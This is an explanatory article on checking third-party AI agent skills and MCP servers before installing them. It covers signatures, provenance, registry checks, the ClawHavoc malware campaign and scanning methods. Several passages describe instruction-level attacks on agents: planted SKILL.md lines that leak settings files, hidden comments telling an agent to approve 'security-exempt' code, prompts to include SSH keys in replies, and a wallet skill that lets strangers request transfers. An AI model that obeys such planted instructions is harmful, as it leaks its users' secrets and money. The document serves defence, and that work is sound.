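# Verifying third-party agent components before deployment, and overriding a refusal

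## What an agent component is and what installing one permits

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing actions on a computer, such as reading files, running commands or sending messages. People extend agents by adding components, which are parts that somebody else wrote. The most common kind is the skill, a folder that contains written instructions for the agent in a file named SKILL.md and often scripts the agent can run. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for requests between agents and outside software. "Plugin" is a looser term that products generally use for a package that adds code to the agent program itself. One plugin may bundle several skills and server settings.

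The publisher is whoever writes or uploads a component, and a registry is a public or private catalogue that others install it from. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what is installed in it. Operators usually have to decide whether to install a component before anyone has established how it behaves.

### Where components come from

Outside publishers supply the components in the public registries, which have grown very fast. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the skill format on October 16, 2025, according to Red Hat Developer. That December, the company announced in an update to *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) that it had made the format an open standard. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 98,380 skills on two community registries in January 2026.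 Both registries mostly index what their crawlers find in public code repositories, and neither vets the entries.

ClawHub, the registry for an open-source agent named OpenClaw, started later and smaller. *ClawHavoc* (2026), an audit by the security company Koi, reports 2,857 skills around the start of February 2026 and more than 10,700 by February 16. A dataset listed on AlphaNeural contains 26,502 ClawHub skill records up to March 18. In an undated promotional listing on hunted.space, ClawHub's promoters claim over 52,700 tools, a figure that appears to include plugins.

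Users also get skills from colleagues. Anthropic presented skills partly as a way for organisations to write down and share their own procedures, and one employee may pass such a skill to another without using a registry. Liu et al. did not count privately shared skills, so the public figures understate how many are in use.

Agents can also write skills themselves. Anthropic advises developers to ask Claude to turn its successful approaches into a reusable skill, and hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 systems for creating skills, many of them automatic. Some run unit tests before adding a new skill to the agent's library, some have another language model judge it, and at least one does not check it at all. A skill that an agent writes has no hostile publisher,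 but it can preserve a mistake, or an instruction that an attacker planted in a document the agent was reading when it wrote the skill. OpenClaw can also search ClawHub for existing skills by itself (Drew, *How OpenClaw Learns New Things*).

### One installation, step by step

Anthropic's example is a skill for working with PDF files. Suppose an operator finds a similar skill on a registry and enters the install command.

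The installer fetches a skill as a folder, which at this point is only a set of files on disk. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only SKILL.md, and the publisher may add scripts, reference documents, templates or any other files. OpenClaw's install command accepts a ClawHub entry, a Git repository or a local folder.

The text first takes effect when the agent next starts up and copies the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A description can run to 1,024 characters, and it stays in the model's context (the text the model uses to work out its next step) in every session, including those that have nothing to do with PDFs.

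When a user asks the agent to fill in a form, the model matches the request to the skill's description and opens the full SKILL.md, whose body has no format restrictions. That file may direct the model to others, as in Anthropic's example, where the model then reads a separate file of form-filling instructions. The model now has the publisher's text in the same stream as the user's and the operator's.

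Finally, the agent may run a script. Anthropic's PDF skill includes a Python program that extracts form fields, and Claude can run it without loading its code into context. This is efficient, but it means the model can start a program it has never read. The script runs with the agent's permissions, which Red Hat Developer notes are often the same as the user's. In that case, it can open any file the user can, including files that hold passwords and access keys. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes installation as handing over complete control of the agent's identity, because a skill can act through accounts the agent has already logged in to. That is true of an agent running in an ordinary user account, but an operator who confines the agent to a container (an isolated environment with its own files and limited network access) hands over much less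 control.

Badhe and colleagues write down the rule that a more careful system would enforce. Let *T*<sub>s</sub> be the set of tools that a skill declares, and *T*<sub>permitted</sub> the set that the agent's current situation allows. The skill may activate only if

*T*<sub>s</sub> ⊆ *T*<sub>permitted</sub>

that is, only if every tool on its list is also on the permitted list. The skill format itself offers little help here. It has an optional, experimental field named `allowed-tools`, which Red Hat Developer recommends as a way to limit what the agent can use. The specification, however, defines the field as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run". Approving one tool in advance does not forbid the rest, support for the field varies between agents, and the publisher is the one who fills it in.

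### How an MCP server differs from a skill

An MCP server reaches the model by another route. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server can be a process on the user's own machine or a remote service. The agent's client software first requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description, and schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. When the model picks a tool, the client sends a second request with the inputs filled in, and the server returns a result.

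This gives the operator a narrow channel to watch, because each call is a separate message that the client can log, display or refuse. Skills have no such channel. Once the model has read a skill's instructions, they can influence anything the agent does next, and no single message shows when they did.

Still, MCP servers are not inherently safe. The Model Context Protocol's rules for tools only recommend logging and user confirmation, so a given client may do neither. Even a complete log of calls shows only what the agent requested and what the server returned, not what else the server did in between. A local server is also a downloaded program, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that such servers run with the same privileges as the client. In that respect, a local server is no safer than a script inside a skill. A remote server leaves no code on the operator's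 machine, but someone else controls its code, and the operator cannot read it and may not notice when it changes.

Badhe and colleagues rate tools as verifiable before use because they have schemas, and skills as only partly verifiable. This overstates how well tools can be verified, since a schema specifies the form of the inputs but not what the program does with them.

### Why a skill is not an ordinary software package

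Ordinary packages can also run with the user's rights, and criminals have been planting malware in them for years. But the harmful part of a skill need not be code. Liu and colleagues distinguish code-level attacks, which work through bundled scripts, from instruction-level attacks, which work through the wording of SKILL.md. For example, a line in that file could ask the agent to attach the project's settings file to every report "for debugging". A malware scanner would treat the line as documentation, but the model may follow it, using tools it already has. The attacker does not need to break in, because the operator has already granted the access.

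Attackers used to exploit databases in a related way, by typing commands into fields meant for data. Programmers solved this with prepared statements, which keep commands and data separate. Red Hat Developer points out that no comparable control reliably separates data from instructions in a model's prompt. Skills are harder still to check, because an operator installs one so that the agent will follow its instructions. A check must therefore determine which instructions serve the skill's advertised purpose, since it cannot remove them all. This requires a judgment about what the instructions mean, and reasonable reviewers may disagree.

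Tool descriptions from MCP servers raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale, as they too are sentences that enter the model's context.

### ClawHavoc

A campaign on ClawHub in early 2026 made this researchers' worry a practical one. OpenClaw, formerly called Moltbot and Clawdbot, had quickly become popular as a personal and professional assistant, SC Media reported. Its users connect it to their email, calendars and messaging accounts. By default, ClawHub let anyone upload a skill, according to The Hacker News (2026).

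Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, audited all 2,857 skills then on the registry with the help of his own OpenClaw agent, and validated the findings himself. He classed 341 of them, about 12 percent, as malicious. Of these, 335 appeared to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers, automatic updaters and misspelt versions of ClawHub's own command-line tool. Their documentation looked professional, and the main lure was a plain-English "Prerequisites" section in each one, stating that the skill needed another program to work. Windows users were to download a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners could not look inside. Mac users were to copy a command from a code-sharing site and paste it into the terminal. The command displayed a harmless-looking address but decoded a hidden one and fetched a second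 script from it. That script downloaded and ran the final program. Koi identified the Mac program as Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, the keys used to log in to other machines, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

None of this required malicious code in the skill folder. A person, or an agent with terminal access, only had to read the instructions and follow them.

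The remaining six skills attacked users in other ways. Three used a fake authentication tool, which on Macs came from the same server address as the main campaign's malware, so the same people may well have made them. Two contained a working search tool for prediction markets with one extra line, about 180 lines into the code, that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The line ran when the user made an ordinary search, so a reviewer who checked only what happens during installation would have missed it. The last skill posed as a weather tool, read the file where the agent keeps its secrets, and sent the contents to an outside address.

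Koi's count calls for some caution, because the company sells software for controlling what employees install and its figures by category add up to slightly more than its total. But OpenSourceMalware flagged the campaign independently, and Unit 42 cites Trend Micro's separate confirmation that ClawHub skills were distributing Atomic Stealer. The share of skills that were malicious is much less certain. According to Unit 42, Bitdefender put it at around 17 percent of the skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks. Koi's February 16 update raised the number of malicious skills to 824, but the registry had nearly quadrupled by then, so the share had fallen below 8 percent. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* relays a higher count, with 677 packages from a single account. Liu and colleagues, using a stricter test, confirmed only 157 malicious skills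 among more than 98,000 on the two registries they studied. ClawHub was under attack in February 2026, so its figures should not be taken as typical of registries in general. All of these figures count uploads, so they don't show how many people lost data.

ClawHub responded by adding a way to report skills and later introduced automated scanning, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked between February and May. Koi released a skill named Clawdex that checks other skills against a database of known malicious ones. Users could install it from ClawHub, where Koi's later scans also found fake security scanners. When the skill format launched, Anthropic advised users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly, reading every bundled file. That is sound advice for one skill, but Koi thinks manual review cannot keep up once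 a registry holds more than 2,000.

### The choices open to an operator

Any check that replaces manual review will make mistakes. Its recall is the share of harmful components it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless components it flags. For example, a scanner that flagged 300 of Koi's 341 malicious skills and 126 of the other 2,516 would have a recall of 88 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

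The harm from failing to detect a malicious component depends on what the agent can do. An irreversible action is one that the system cannot undo on its own, such as sending an email or deleting a remote file. Uninstalling the weather skill would not have retrieved the secrets it had already sent.

An operator can refuse a component and go without its function, or have someone write a replacement, which also needs checking. They can install it with restrictions, for example in a container with no network access and no stored passwords, which works well for a PDF skill but badly for one meant to send email. They can also install it normally, with all the rights described above. If a gate, meaning the check that allows or blocks installations, has already refused the component, an authorised person can override the refusal and install it anyway. The component then has the same access as one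 that passed, unless that person adds restrictions.

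## What a signature, a publisher's name and a declaration establish

An operator choosing among these options usually starts with what comes attached to the component, such as a publisher's name, a digital signature or a list of the access it needs. These can support four separate claims:

- The files are unchanged since an earlier moment.
- They come from a particular publisher.
- They declare certain capabilities, meaning actions such as reading a folder or contacting a host.
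- The component behaves as declared.

Evidence for one of the earlier claims does not prove good behaviour, though people often treat it as proof. Suppose an operator installs a PDF skill from a software company they know. Its manifest, the file declaring a component's identity, version and capabilities, lists reading and writing files in one folder. A bundled script also uploads every form to an outside server. The company signed the skill with that script inside, perhaps because a dishonest employee added it and nobody noticed. The files match the signature, the key belongs to the company and the manifest is valid, but the skill still steals the forms.

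Operators detect changes with a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file's contents. Any edit produces a different value, so an operator who pins a skill (installs only one exact version) will notice an altered copy. A hash cannot show that two differently worded skills are the same skill. *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) proposes a looser fingerprint that can recognise a tampered copy and locate the change, but treats the copy's safety as a separate question.

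A signature links the files to a key. The publisher computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but somebody still has to establish whose key it is.

Declarations are often missing. Destefanis (2026) notes in *Authoring Agent Skills* that a skill's SKILL.md file needs only a name and a description, so a valid skill may declare no capabilities. A declaration can also be accurate but alarming, because a skill that declares access to every file and host could steal passwords while behaving exactly as declared.

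Behaviour is the hardest of the four to establish, because a skill does nothing until a model reads it. As Destefanis points out, any test of a skill tests the skill and the model together. A publisher who signs the folder cannot know which model a customer will use with it. The behaviour of bundled scripts is easier to establish, because developers can test them like any other code.

### How publishers sign skills

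NVIDIA signs the skills it publishes. According to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, a separate file in the skill's folder holds a signature that covers the instructions, scripts and everything else there. Strict verification fails if someone has added a file since signing. NVIDIA recommends the strict setting for production releases, but the sample commands in its announcement of the scheme include an option to ignore unsigned files. That option is risky for skills with scripts. Python looks in a script's own folder when it loads a module, so an attacker could add a file named `json.py` without changing any signed file, and a signed script might then run it.

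NVIDIA says that signing does not prove a skill is safe. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes signing a skill only after scanning it for risky content, having agents attempt tasks with and without it, and documenting its owner and limits. The trial with agents measures whether the skill improves their work, but does not establish that the skill stays within its declared access. NVIDIA's announcement defines "verified" as cataloged, scanned, signed and documented, which is a weaker claim than the one about behaviour that a buyer might take the word to mean.

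In April, GitHub (2026) took a different approach with the `gh skill` command, which records a hash of each installed skill's folder, compares it with the source repository and lets users pin a version. Publishers can also make releases immutable, so that even an administrator cannot change them. Pinning to an immutable release protects users from later changes to it but not from harmful code it already contains, although GitHub claims that it fully protects them if someone takes over the repository.

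The command also writes the skill's repository and hash into SKILL.md, so that copies include them. Anyone who edits a copy can change them, so an operator needs to compare them with the repository. The checks listed in GitHub's *gh-skill-publish* manual cover names, required fields and format. GitHub warns that it does not verify skills and that they may contain hidden instructions or malicious scripts.

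Much of the rest is still only proposed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, recommends author signatures to establish authorship and integrity, and lists monitoring for odd behaviour as a separate measure. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) leaves a signing protocol for skills to future work. Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, wants marketplaces to verify publishers' signatures so that investigators can establish who published an extension and whether it changed. A signature helps with this even when it did not prevent the harm.

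*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, makes the stronger claim that checking the distributor's signature, and any endorsement, prevents attacks like ClawHavoc. But ClawHub let anyone upload, and ClawHavoc's publishers could have signed their own skills. Signatures would have exposed the fake copies of ClawHub's own tool if users knew the genuine key. They would have stopped the wallet trackers and YouTube summarisers only if operators had restricted skills to those from approved signers, and that protection would depend on how carefully someone chose the signers.

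### What a name on the MCP Registry proves

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry, still in preview, is the official public catalogue of MCP servers. It stores descriptions of servers and where to find them, not the software itself. It checks that publishers control the names they publish under, but it does not check the code. Someone who logs in through GitHub as Alice can publish under `io.github.alice`, and the owner of example.com can publish under `com.example` after placing a record in the domain's settings or a file on its website. To publish under an organisation's GitHub name, a person must now be an owner of that organisation, not just a member.

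The MCP Registry also checks that the software and the listing belong together. Its publishing guide requires a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, to contain the server's MCP Registry name. This stops a stranger from listing somebody else's package as their own.

Remote servers have no equivalent check. MCP Registry's *Publishing Remote Servers* explains that the registry confirms control of the name but not of the web address where the server runs. A listing under `com.example` may send users to a machine on an unrelated domain. This gap is serious because the operator also cannot read a remote server's code.

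The check for container images, which package a program with its supporting files, had a different fault. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package*, the check failed open when the site hosting the image refused the registry's request because of heavy traffic, so the registry accepted the listing without confirming ownership. releasealert.dev lists the flaw as affecting versions before 1.7.9 and rates its severity low. That rating seems fair, since the flaw let a publisher attach their name to someone else's image but not change its contents.

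Even when they work, these checks only connect a listing to an account or a domain. The MCP Registry leaves security scanning to package registries and to the marketplaces that reuse its data. Its *moderation policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

### Malicious packages with valid records

Some publishers also provide a provenance attestation, a signed record of where and how a package was built. npm produces these with Sigstore, a set of tools that issues short-lived signing certificates and logs each signature publicly. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that an attestation does not guarantee a package is free of malicious code.

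The warning proved right on May 11, 2026, when someone attacked TanStack, a publisher of JavaScript packages. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) reconstructs the attack. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a standard that grades how well a build system protects its records. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automated workflow ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges. That code put altered files in a shared cache, and TanStack's release workflow later loaded them. This let the attacker copy a login token from the machine's memory and publish to npm as TanStack.

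The attacker released 84 malicious package files across 42 TanStack packages, and the malware spread to more than 170 packages in all. The TanStack files carried valid attestations that named the right repository and workflow and contained no false statements.

Security companies and SLSA's maintainers disagree about what failed. StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, said the packages carried valid Level 3 attestations. The maintainers reply that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which authenticates the record but does not require the build system to isolate one build from another. Level 3 requires that isolation, which the maintainers argue would have blocked the cache attack. They also concede that Level 3 does not establish that the source code is not malicious. A dishonest employee at the PDF company could therefore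 have obtained a valid Level 3 record for the uploading script.

Provenance is still worth having. An impostor who uploads a package with a similar name cannot produce a record from the genuine repository, so Level 2 stops that attack. Operators can also check evidence outside the record. Both workflow runs that published the TanStack malware ended in failure, and SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

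### Metere's argument for treating every skill as unverified

Alfredo Metere, who works at the software company Enclawed, built a general rule on this distinction in May 2026. The argument that Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, puts forward has five steps:

1. A skill influences an agent's prompt, its tool calls and what it writes. A malicious skill can therefore redirect the agent, and operators should treat skills as untrusted code.
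2. A signature shows that a signer endorsed certain files at some point. It does not show that the skill behaves as its manifest states.
3. Without other evidence, the runtime (the program that runs the agent) must ask a person before every irreversible action.
4. People under pressure approve every request, so the safeguard exists in name only.
5. Dropping the safeguard would be worse. A separate process should therefore test what the skill does, and the runtime should stop asking only about what that process covered.

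Metere concludes that every skill should count as unverified until such a process is complete, whoever signed it and wherever it came from.

#### The manifest

Metere defines a skill as

Skill = (*M*, content, *σ*)

where *M* is the manifest, the content is SKILL.md with its scripts and other files, and *σ* is a signature over both. The manifest has five mandatory fields:

- `label` states how sensitive the skill is, in the style of military classification. It has a rank, a set of compartments and a set of limits on release.
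- `caps` lists the declared capabilities.
- `signer` identifies a key in the trust root, the operator's list of accepted signers.
- `version` is a number that only goes up. Once the runtime has seen a newer manifest for a skill, it rejects older ones.
- `verification` gives the skill's verification level.

Publishers choose capabilities from a fixed vocabulary covering actions such as reading files under a given path, contacting a given host, starting a program and making a payment. The vocabulary distinguishes file changes that the runtime can roll back from those it cannot.

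#### The seven loading checks

The runtime runs seven steps before it reads any outside input. If a step fails, the runtime records the failure and does not load the skill.

1. Parse the manifest, and reject it if a mandatory field is missing or an unknown one is present.
2. Find the signer in the trust root.
3. Check the signature against the manifest and the content.
4. Confirm that the signer's clearance is high enough for the skill's label.
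5. Confirm that the clearance of the person running the agent is high enough too.
6. Confirm that the signer has the authority to claim the stated verification level. If the manifest gives no level, use UNVERIFIED.
7. Register the declared capabilities and the level with the runtime's capability gate, which rules on each action while the agent works.

None of the seven steps runs the skill, so the uploading PDF skill would pass them all if the operator had accepted the company as a signer. A stranger's skill from ClawHub would fail at the second step, so UNVERIFIED does not mean "from an unknown publisher". An operator who wants to try a stranger's skill needs an accepted signer to sign it first.

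A developer would also need to fill gaps in the design. The seven steps leave out the rule about older versions. Each entry in the trust root holds a key and a clearance, but not the authority over verification levels that the sixth step relies on.

#### The four levels

The level determines which irreversible actions the agent may take without asking. The agent may take reversible actions without asking at every level, because the runtime holds the changes in a buffer and can discard them.

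| Level | Evidence required | Irreversible actions allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|
| UNVERIFIED | None | None, even if the manifest declares them |
| DECLARED | An accepted signer has examined the content and attests that its effects stay within the declared capabilities | Declared actions |
| TESTED | The attestation, plus adversarial test runs in which the log of approved actions matches the changes observed | Declared actions, with the same comparison repeated during the session |
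| FORMAL | A machine-checkable proof that the skill stays within its declared capabilities | Same as TESTED |

In the May 18 paper, Metere called FORMAL aspirational. Eight days later Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposed a way to reach it. He defines staying within the declaration as

Π<sub>C</sub>(*τ*) ⊆ *D*

where *τ* is the full sequence of tool calls and script effects in a session, Π<sub>C</sub>(*τ*) is the set of capabilities that appear in it, and *D* is the declared set. The method analyses the scripts, checks each tool call against the declaration and searches possible sequences of calls for a violation. With ten declared capabilities and sequences of eight calls, there are (10 + 1)<sup>8</sup>, or about 214 million, sequences to search. The proof does not cover the model itself. Metere assumes that the model may attempt anything, and relies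 on the runtime to intercept it.

### Where the argument holds and where it is weaker

The point about signatures is sound. NVIDIA, npm and SLSA all concede it about systems they maintain, despite having an incentive to present them well. Metere, by contrast, gains if operators decide they need a runtime of this kind, because Enclawed maintains the open-source framework that serves as the reference implementation, and he drew the schema from it.

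The steps about human approval are less well supported. Metere claims, plausibly, that people under pressure approve everything, but he does not measure this. In his main experiment, a program approved every request automatically, so the results cannot show how people would behave.

An operator running an unverified skill also doesn't have to ask a person to approve every action. In Metere's own design, the runtime sends each request to a "broker", which may be a person or a written policy that allows or denies actions mechanically. An operator could write a policy that lets an unverified skill post to one internal channel and denies everything else, so nobody would have to approve individual requests. Writing such a policy takes work, and a bad one will let harmful actions through, but the paper omits this option when it presents a choice between endless prompts and verification.

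The levels also fit the conclusion poorly, because the agent gains the most freedom at DECLARED, which requires no test. At this level, the agent stops asking about declared actions. This relies on a signer having read the skill and, in the paper's words, on "the signer's professional reputation". TESTED adds monitoring but permits nothing more. A signer who attests to behaviour makes a stronger statement than one who only releases files, and the operator knows whom to hold responsible. But an operator could relax the safeguard because one person has read the code, which is much less than the separate testing the argument calls for.

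The paper is also inconsistent about undeclared actions. Under Section 3.5, the gate denies any capability missing from the manifest, regardless of the skill's content. Under Section 4.1, an irreversible call outside the manifest goes to the broker, which may refer it to a person. If the agent itself tried to upload a user's forms, the rule in Section 3.5 would stop it, but under Section 4.1 a busy employee might approve it. The follow-up paper's rule is to deny undeclared calls outright, which is the safer reading. That rule also makes the manifest useful even when the publisher is dishonest, because the runtime enforces the manifest as a limit.

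That works only for actions that pass through the gate. If the PDF skill declares that it needs to start a script, the gate detects the script starting but may not detect the upload the script then makes. Metere separately requires the runtime to block network traffic by default, which would help if the block also covers programs the agent has started. He also assumes that every agent using the SKILL.md format sends its actions through a step the runtime can intercept. *skills registry threat models* (2026) describes an exception in which some loaders run a command embedded in the skill file before the model is involved, so a gate on the model's tool calls would not catch it.

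### A publisher's record as evidence

Metere is right that a good source does not prove good behaviour, but it does change the odds. Suppose that 1 percent of skills are harmful, and that established publishers supply half of the harmless skills but only a tenth of the harmful ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a skill from an established publisher is harmful are

(1/99) × (0.1/0.5) = 1/495

or about 0.2 percent, a fifth of the original risk. The figures are invented, but the source of a component makes a real difference. Koi found a far larger share of malicious skills on ClawHub than Liu and colleagues found on two other registries, and the stricter test that Liu and colleagues used probably explains only part of that gap. A bad record can be even more informative. One ClawHub account reportedly uploaded hundreds of malicious packages, and after the first few an operator could reasonably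 have refused the rest unseen.

A publisher's good record is weaker evidence, because it describes the people who usually control the account. On May 11, an operator who relied on TanStack's name would have installed malware from the genuine account. Attackers have good reason to take over trusted publishers' accounts, because those publishers' packages reach more people and receive less scrutiny. Honest new publishers also have no record to show.

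Reputation is also better evidence about intentions than about mistakes. A colleague's skill is unlikely to be an attack, but it may still delete the wrong files. When an agent writes a skill for itself, there may be no publisher's record to consult. Metere includes such an agent among the attackers his design must withstand. Under his design, the agent cannot load its new skill during the same session, and the runtime will load it at the next start only if an accepted signer has signed it.

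## Inspecting a component without running it

Static analysis means inspecting a component without running it. A skill's folder can be inspected this way before anyone signs or installs the skill, with little danger to the operator because nothing in the folder runs. The methods range from a person reading the files to software that tries to prove what they can do. The PDF skill that secretly uploads every form is a useful test of each method because its signature and manifest were both valid.

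### A person reading the files

The reviewer opens every file, including the scripts, asks whether each step serves the skill's advertised purpose, and gives a judgment with reasons. A competent reviewer who reached the upload line in the PDF skill would probably object, because filling in a form on the user's own machine does not require an outside server.

For *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two researchers with experience in penetration testing (authorized attacks on systems to find weaknesses) each read the same 200 skills. They looked for 14 patterns from a fixed list and did not see what the team's software had found. Each skill took 15 to 30 minutes. Their agreement on whether a skill was vulnerable at all scored 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They still disagreed about some aspect of 34 skills,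 mostly because the same code could be a legitimate function or an attack.

At that pace, one person would need between 7,800 and 15,600 hours to read all 31,132 skills in the study, which supports Koi's doubts about reviewing a whole registry by hand. But an operator who installs ten skills a year has time to spend half an hour on each.

Reviewers can also miss text that their screen does not show. Comments in a web-style document appear in the raw file but not on the formatted page. One code-review skill in the study, with 312 stars on GitHub, contained such comments instructing the agent to approve any code labelled "security-exempt". Reviewers also cannot inspect content that is not in the skill's folder. Snyk (2026), a software security company, found that 2.9 percent of skills on ClawHub fetch content from an outside address while they run. Whoever controls that address can change the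 content after the review.

### Scanning for suspicious patterns

A rule-based scanner searches the text of the same files for patterns, such as a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. It returns a list of matches, usually with a location and severity for each. It is fast and gives the same results every time.

Liu, Wang and colleagues' rules include one for scripts that send data to a web address, so they would probably flag the PDF skill. They would also flag a legitimate skill that submits a form to the tax office. Of the 200 skills that the two researchers read, 63 were vulnerable. The rules alone flagged 91.2 percent of the vulnerable skills (recall), and 71.4 percent of the skills they flagged were vulnerable (precision). Many of the false alarms came from scripts that read environment variables. Programs keep both ordinary settings and passwords there, so legitimate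 code routinely reads them.

Rules did much worse in a test on real malware. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, ran part of Cisco's skill scanner on 44 malicious skills from public registries and 410 harmless ones. It caught 17 of the 44, and about four in five of the skills it flagged were harmless. Liu, Wang and colleagues had tested whether their rules could find the insecure patterns those rules were written for, while Wu and colleagues tested whether Cisco's rules could find deliberate attacks. The second result is therefore more relevant to operators worried about attackers.

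A clean scan is weak evidence that a component is safe, and Cisco warns in its own documentation that "no findings does not mean no risk". Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (2026) found that static scanners missed most malicious skills once someone had altered the skills' appearance.

### Review by a language model

A language model can read the whole folder and return a verdict with its evidence. Unlike a fixed rule, it can interpret sentences. Liu, Wang and colleagues give the example of a skill that contains an instruction to summarise the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and include them in the agent's reply. The skill contains no suspicious code, and a rule would catch it only if someone had anticipated the wording.

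Claude 3.5 Sonnet filtered the results of cheaper tools. The study's rules and LLM Guard, an open-source set of detectors for things like hidden text and manipulative prompts, picked out 12,847 candidates. Claude then read each one and scored it for four kinds of vulnerability. On the 200 labelled skills, adding Claude's review raised precision from 71.4 to 86.7 percent but lowered recall from 91.2 to 82.5 percent. The full system found 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137. Four of those eight were legitimate security tools, and two only showed dangerous code as an example in their documentation.

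A later model was even less likely to flag a skill. Wu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the raw files and asked for a single security audit of each skill. It wrongly flagged 3 of 502 harmless skills but caught 14 of the 44 real malicious ones.

Model verdicts can also vary between runs and with the wording of the prompt. When Liu, Wang and colleagues ran their classifier three times on the same candidates, 94.5 percent of the verdicts were identical, and agreement fell to 91 percent when they reworded the prompt. If a gate sometimes refuses a skill and later accepts the same files, employees will learn to resubmit.

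*Semia* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a skill named clawnads, which gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet and lets it deal with other agents. The skill's instructions require the operator's approval for payments to external wallets but allow instant transfers between agents. They also tell the agent to read and answer every message from other agents. A stranger could therefore ask the agent to send $500 to "my agent account", and the model might comply. In one review, a model noticed the unapproved transfers and reported them with medium confidence. In another, it described the trading as intentional and missed the problem. VirusTotal, which checks files for malware, rated the skill benign, which was correct only in that the skill contains no malware.

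### Comparing declared with apparent capabilities

Reviewers who look for bad behaviour have to decide what counts as bad. Wu and colleagues, who work at Palo Alto Networks, avoid part of that question by comparing a skill with its own description. They call the method behavioural integrity verification. For a skill *s*, let *D*(*s*) be the set of capabilities that its metadata declares, and *A*(*s*) the set that its code and instructions appear to use. Both sets come from one list of 29 capabilities, covering network access, files, running programs, environment settings, encoding, credentials and attempts to control the agent through its instructions. The method then computes two differences:

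*U*(*s*) = *A*(*s*) \ *D*(*s*)

*O*(*s*) = *D*(*s*) \ *A*(*s*)

*U*(*s*) contains the capabilities the skill uses without declaring, and *O*(*s*) contains those it declares but never uses. The PDF skill declares that it reads and writes files. Its script does both and also sends data over the network, so *U*(*s*) contains the network capability and *O*(*s*) is empty. The mismatch is visible even though the signature is genuine, and finding it doesn't require deciding whether the company was dishonest.

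To fill in *D*(*s*), ordinary software reads the structured fields of the metadata, and a language model reads the free-text descriptions and must quote the passage that supports each capability it reports. For *A*(*s*), another model reads the instructions while code analysers examine the scripts. In Python, the analysers can follow data from a source, such as a password file, through several functions to a network request. In JavaScript and shell scripts, they detect a transfer only when its source and destination are in the same file, so they miss some. The system then lists mismatches with supporting evidence and warns about dangerous combinations, such as downloading a file and then running it.

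The method can miss a serious attack because it records that data leaves the machine but not where it goes. Suppose the PDF company honestly declares that its skill sends forms to its own service. A script that sends them to a thief instead would produce the same two sets. A dishonest publisher can also declare every capability so that *U*(*s*) is empty, although the warnings about combinations may still flag the skill.

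*SkillConsist* (2026) proposes a finer comparison that records the condition, object and effect of each behaviour. For example, a script might delete a file without asking the user, although its documentation says it deletes files only after the user confirms. A comparison of capabilities alone would find no mismatch, because both the script and the documentation involve deleting files, but the conditions contradict each other. SkillConsist labels each pair of behaviours as supported, contradicted or unknown. The "unknown" label shows an operator that the evidence was incomplete, which a simple pass would hide.

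Wu and colleagues also built a malware detector on top of their comparison. It caught 28 of the 44 real malicious skills, twice as many as the same model reading the raw files. They report a much better overall result, an F1 score of 0.949, where F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). But 360 of the 404 malicious skills in that test were artificial attacks the team generated with other researchers' methods. Recall was at least 96 percent on those and 64 percent on the real ones. An operator should expect recall closer to the lower figure. The detector also flagged 11 of 502 harmless skills, or 2.2 percent. At that rate, it would produce about 1,100 false alarms across a registry of 50,000 skills.

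### Formal analysis

Formal analysis tries to establish that no possible run of a component can break a stated rule. The SkillFortify tool, which Varun Pratap Bhardwaj presents in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, applies it to declared capabilities. For each of eight resources, including files, the network and the shell (the program that runs typed commands), the tool assigns one of four levels of access:

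NONE ⊑ READ ⊑ WRITE ⊑ ADMIN

Fixed rules infer the level from the skill's contents. Any web address implies READ access to the network, and any request that sends data implies WRITE. A skill passes if, for every resource *r*,

*Cap*<sub>I</sub>(*s*)(*r*) ⊑ *Cap*<sub>D</sub>(*s*)(*r*)

where *Cap*<sub>I</sub> is the inferred level and *Cap*<sub>D</sub> the declared one. The PDF skill fails, because its script needs WRITE access to the network and its manifest declares none. The rules deliberately overestimate, so that a pass can support a strong conclusion: if the tool finds no violation, then no run of the skill exceeds the declared access.

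That theorem covers only the operations that the tool extracts. It doesn't cover commands that a script assembles from fragments while it runs, or anything the model does after reading the skill's prose. The tool also needs a declaration to compare against, and many skills lack one.

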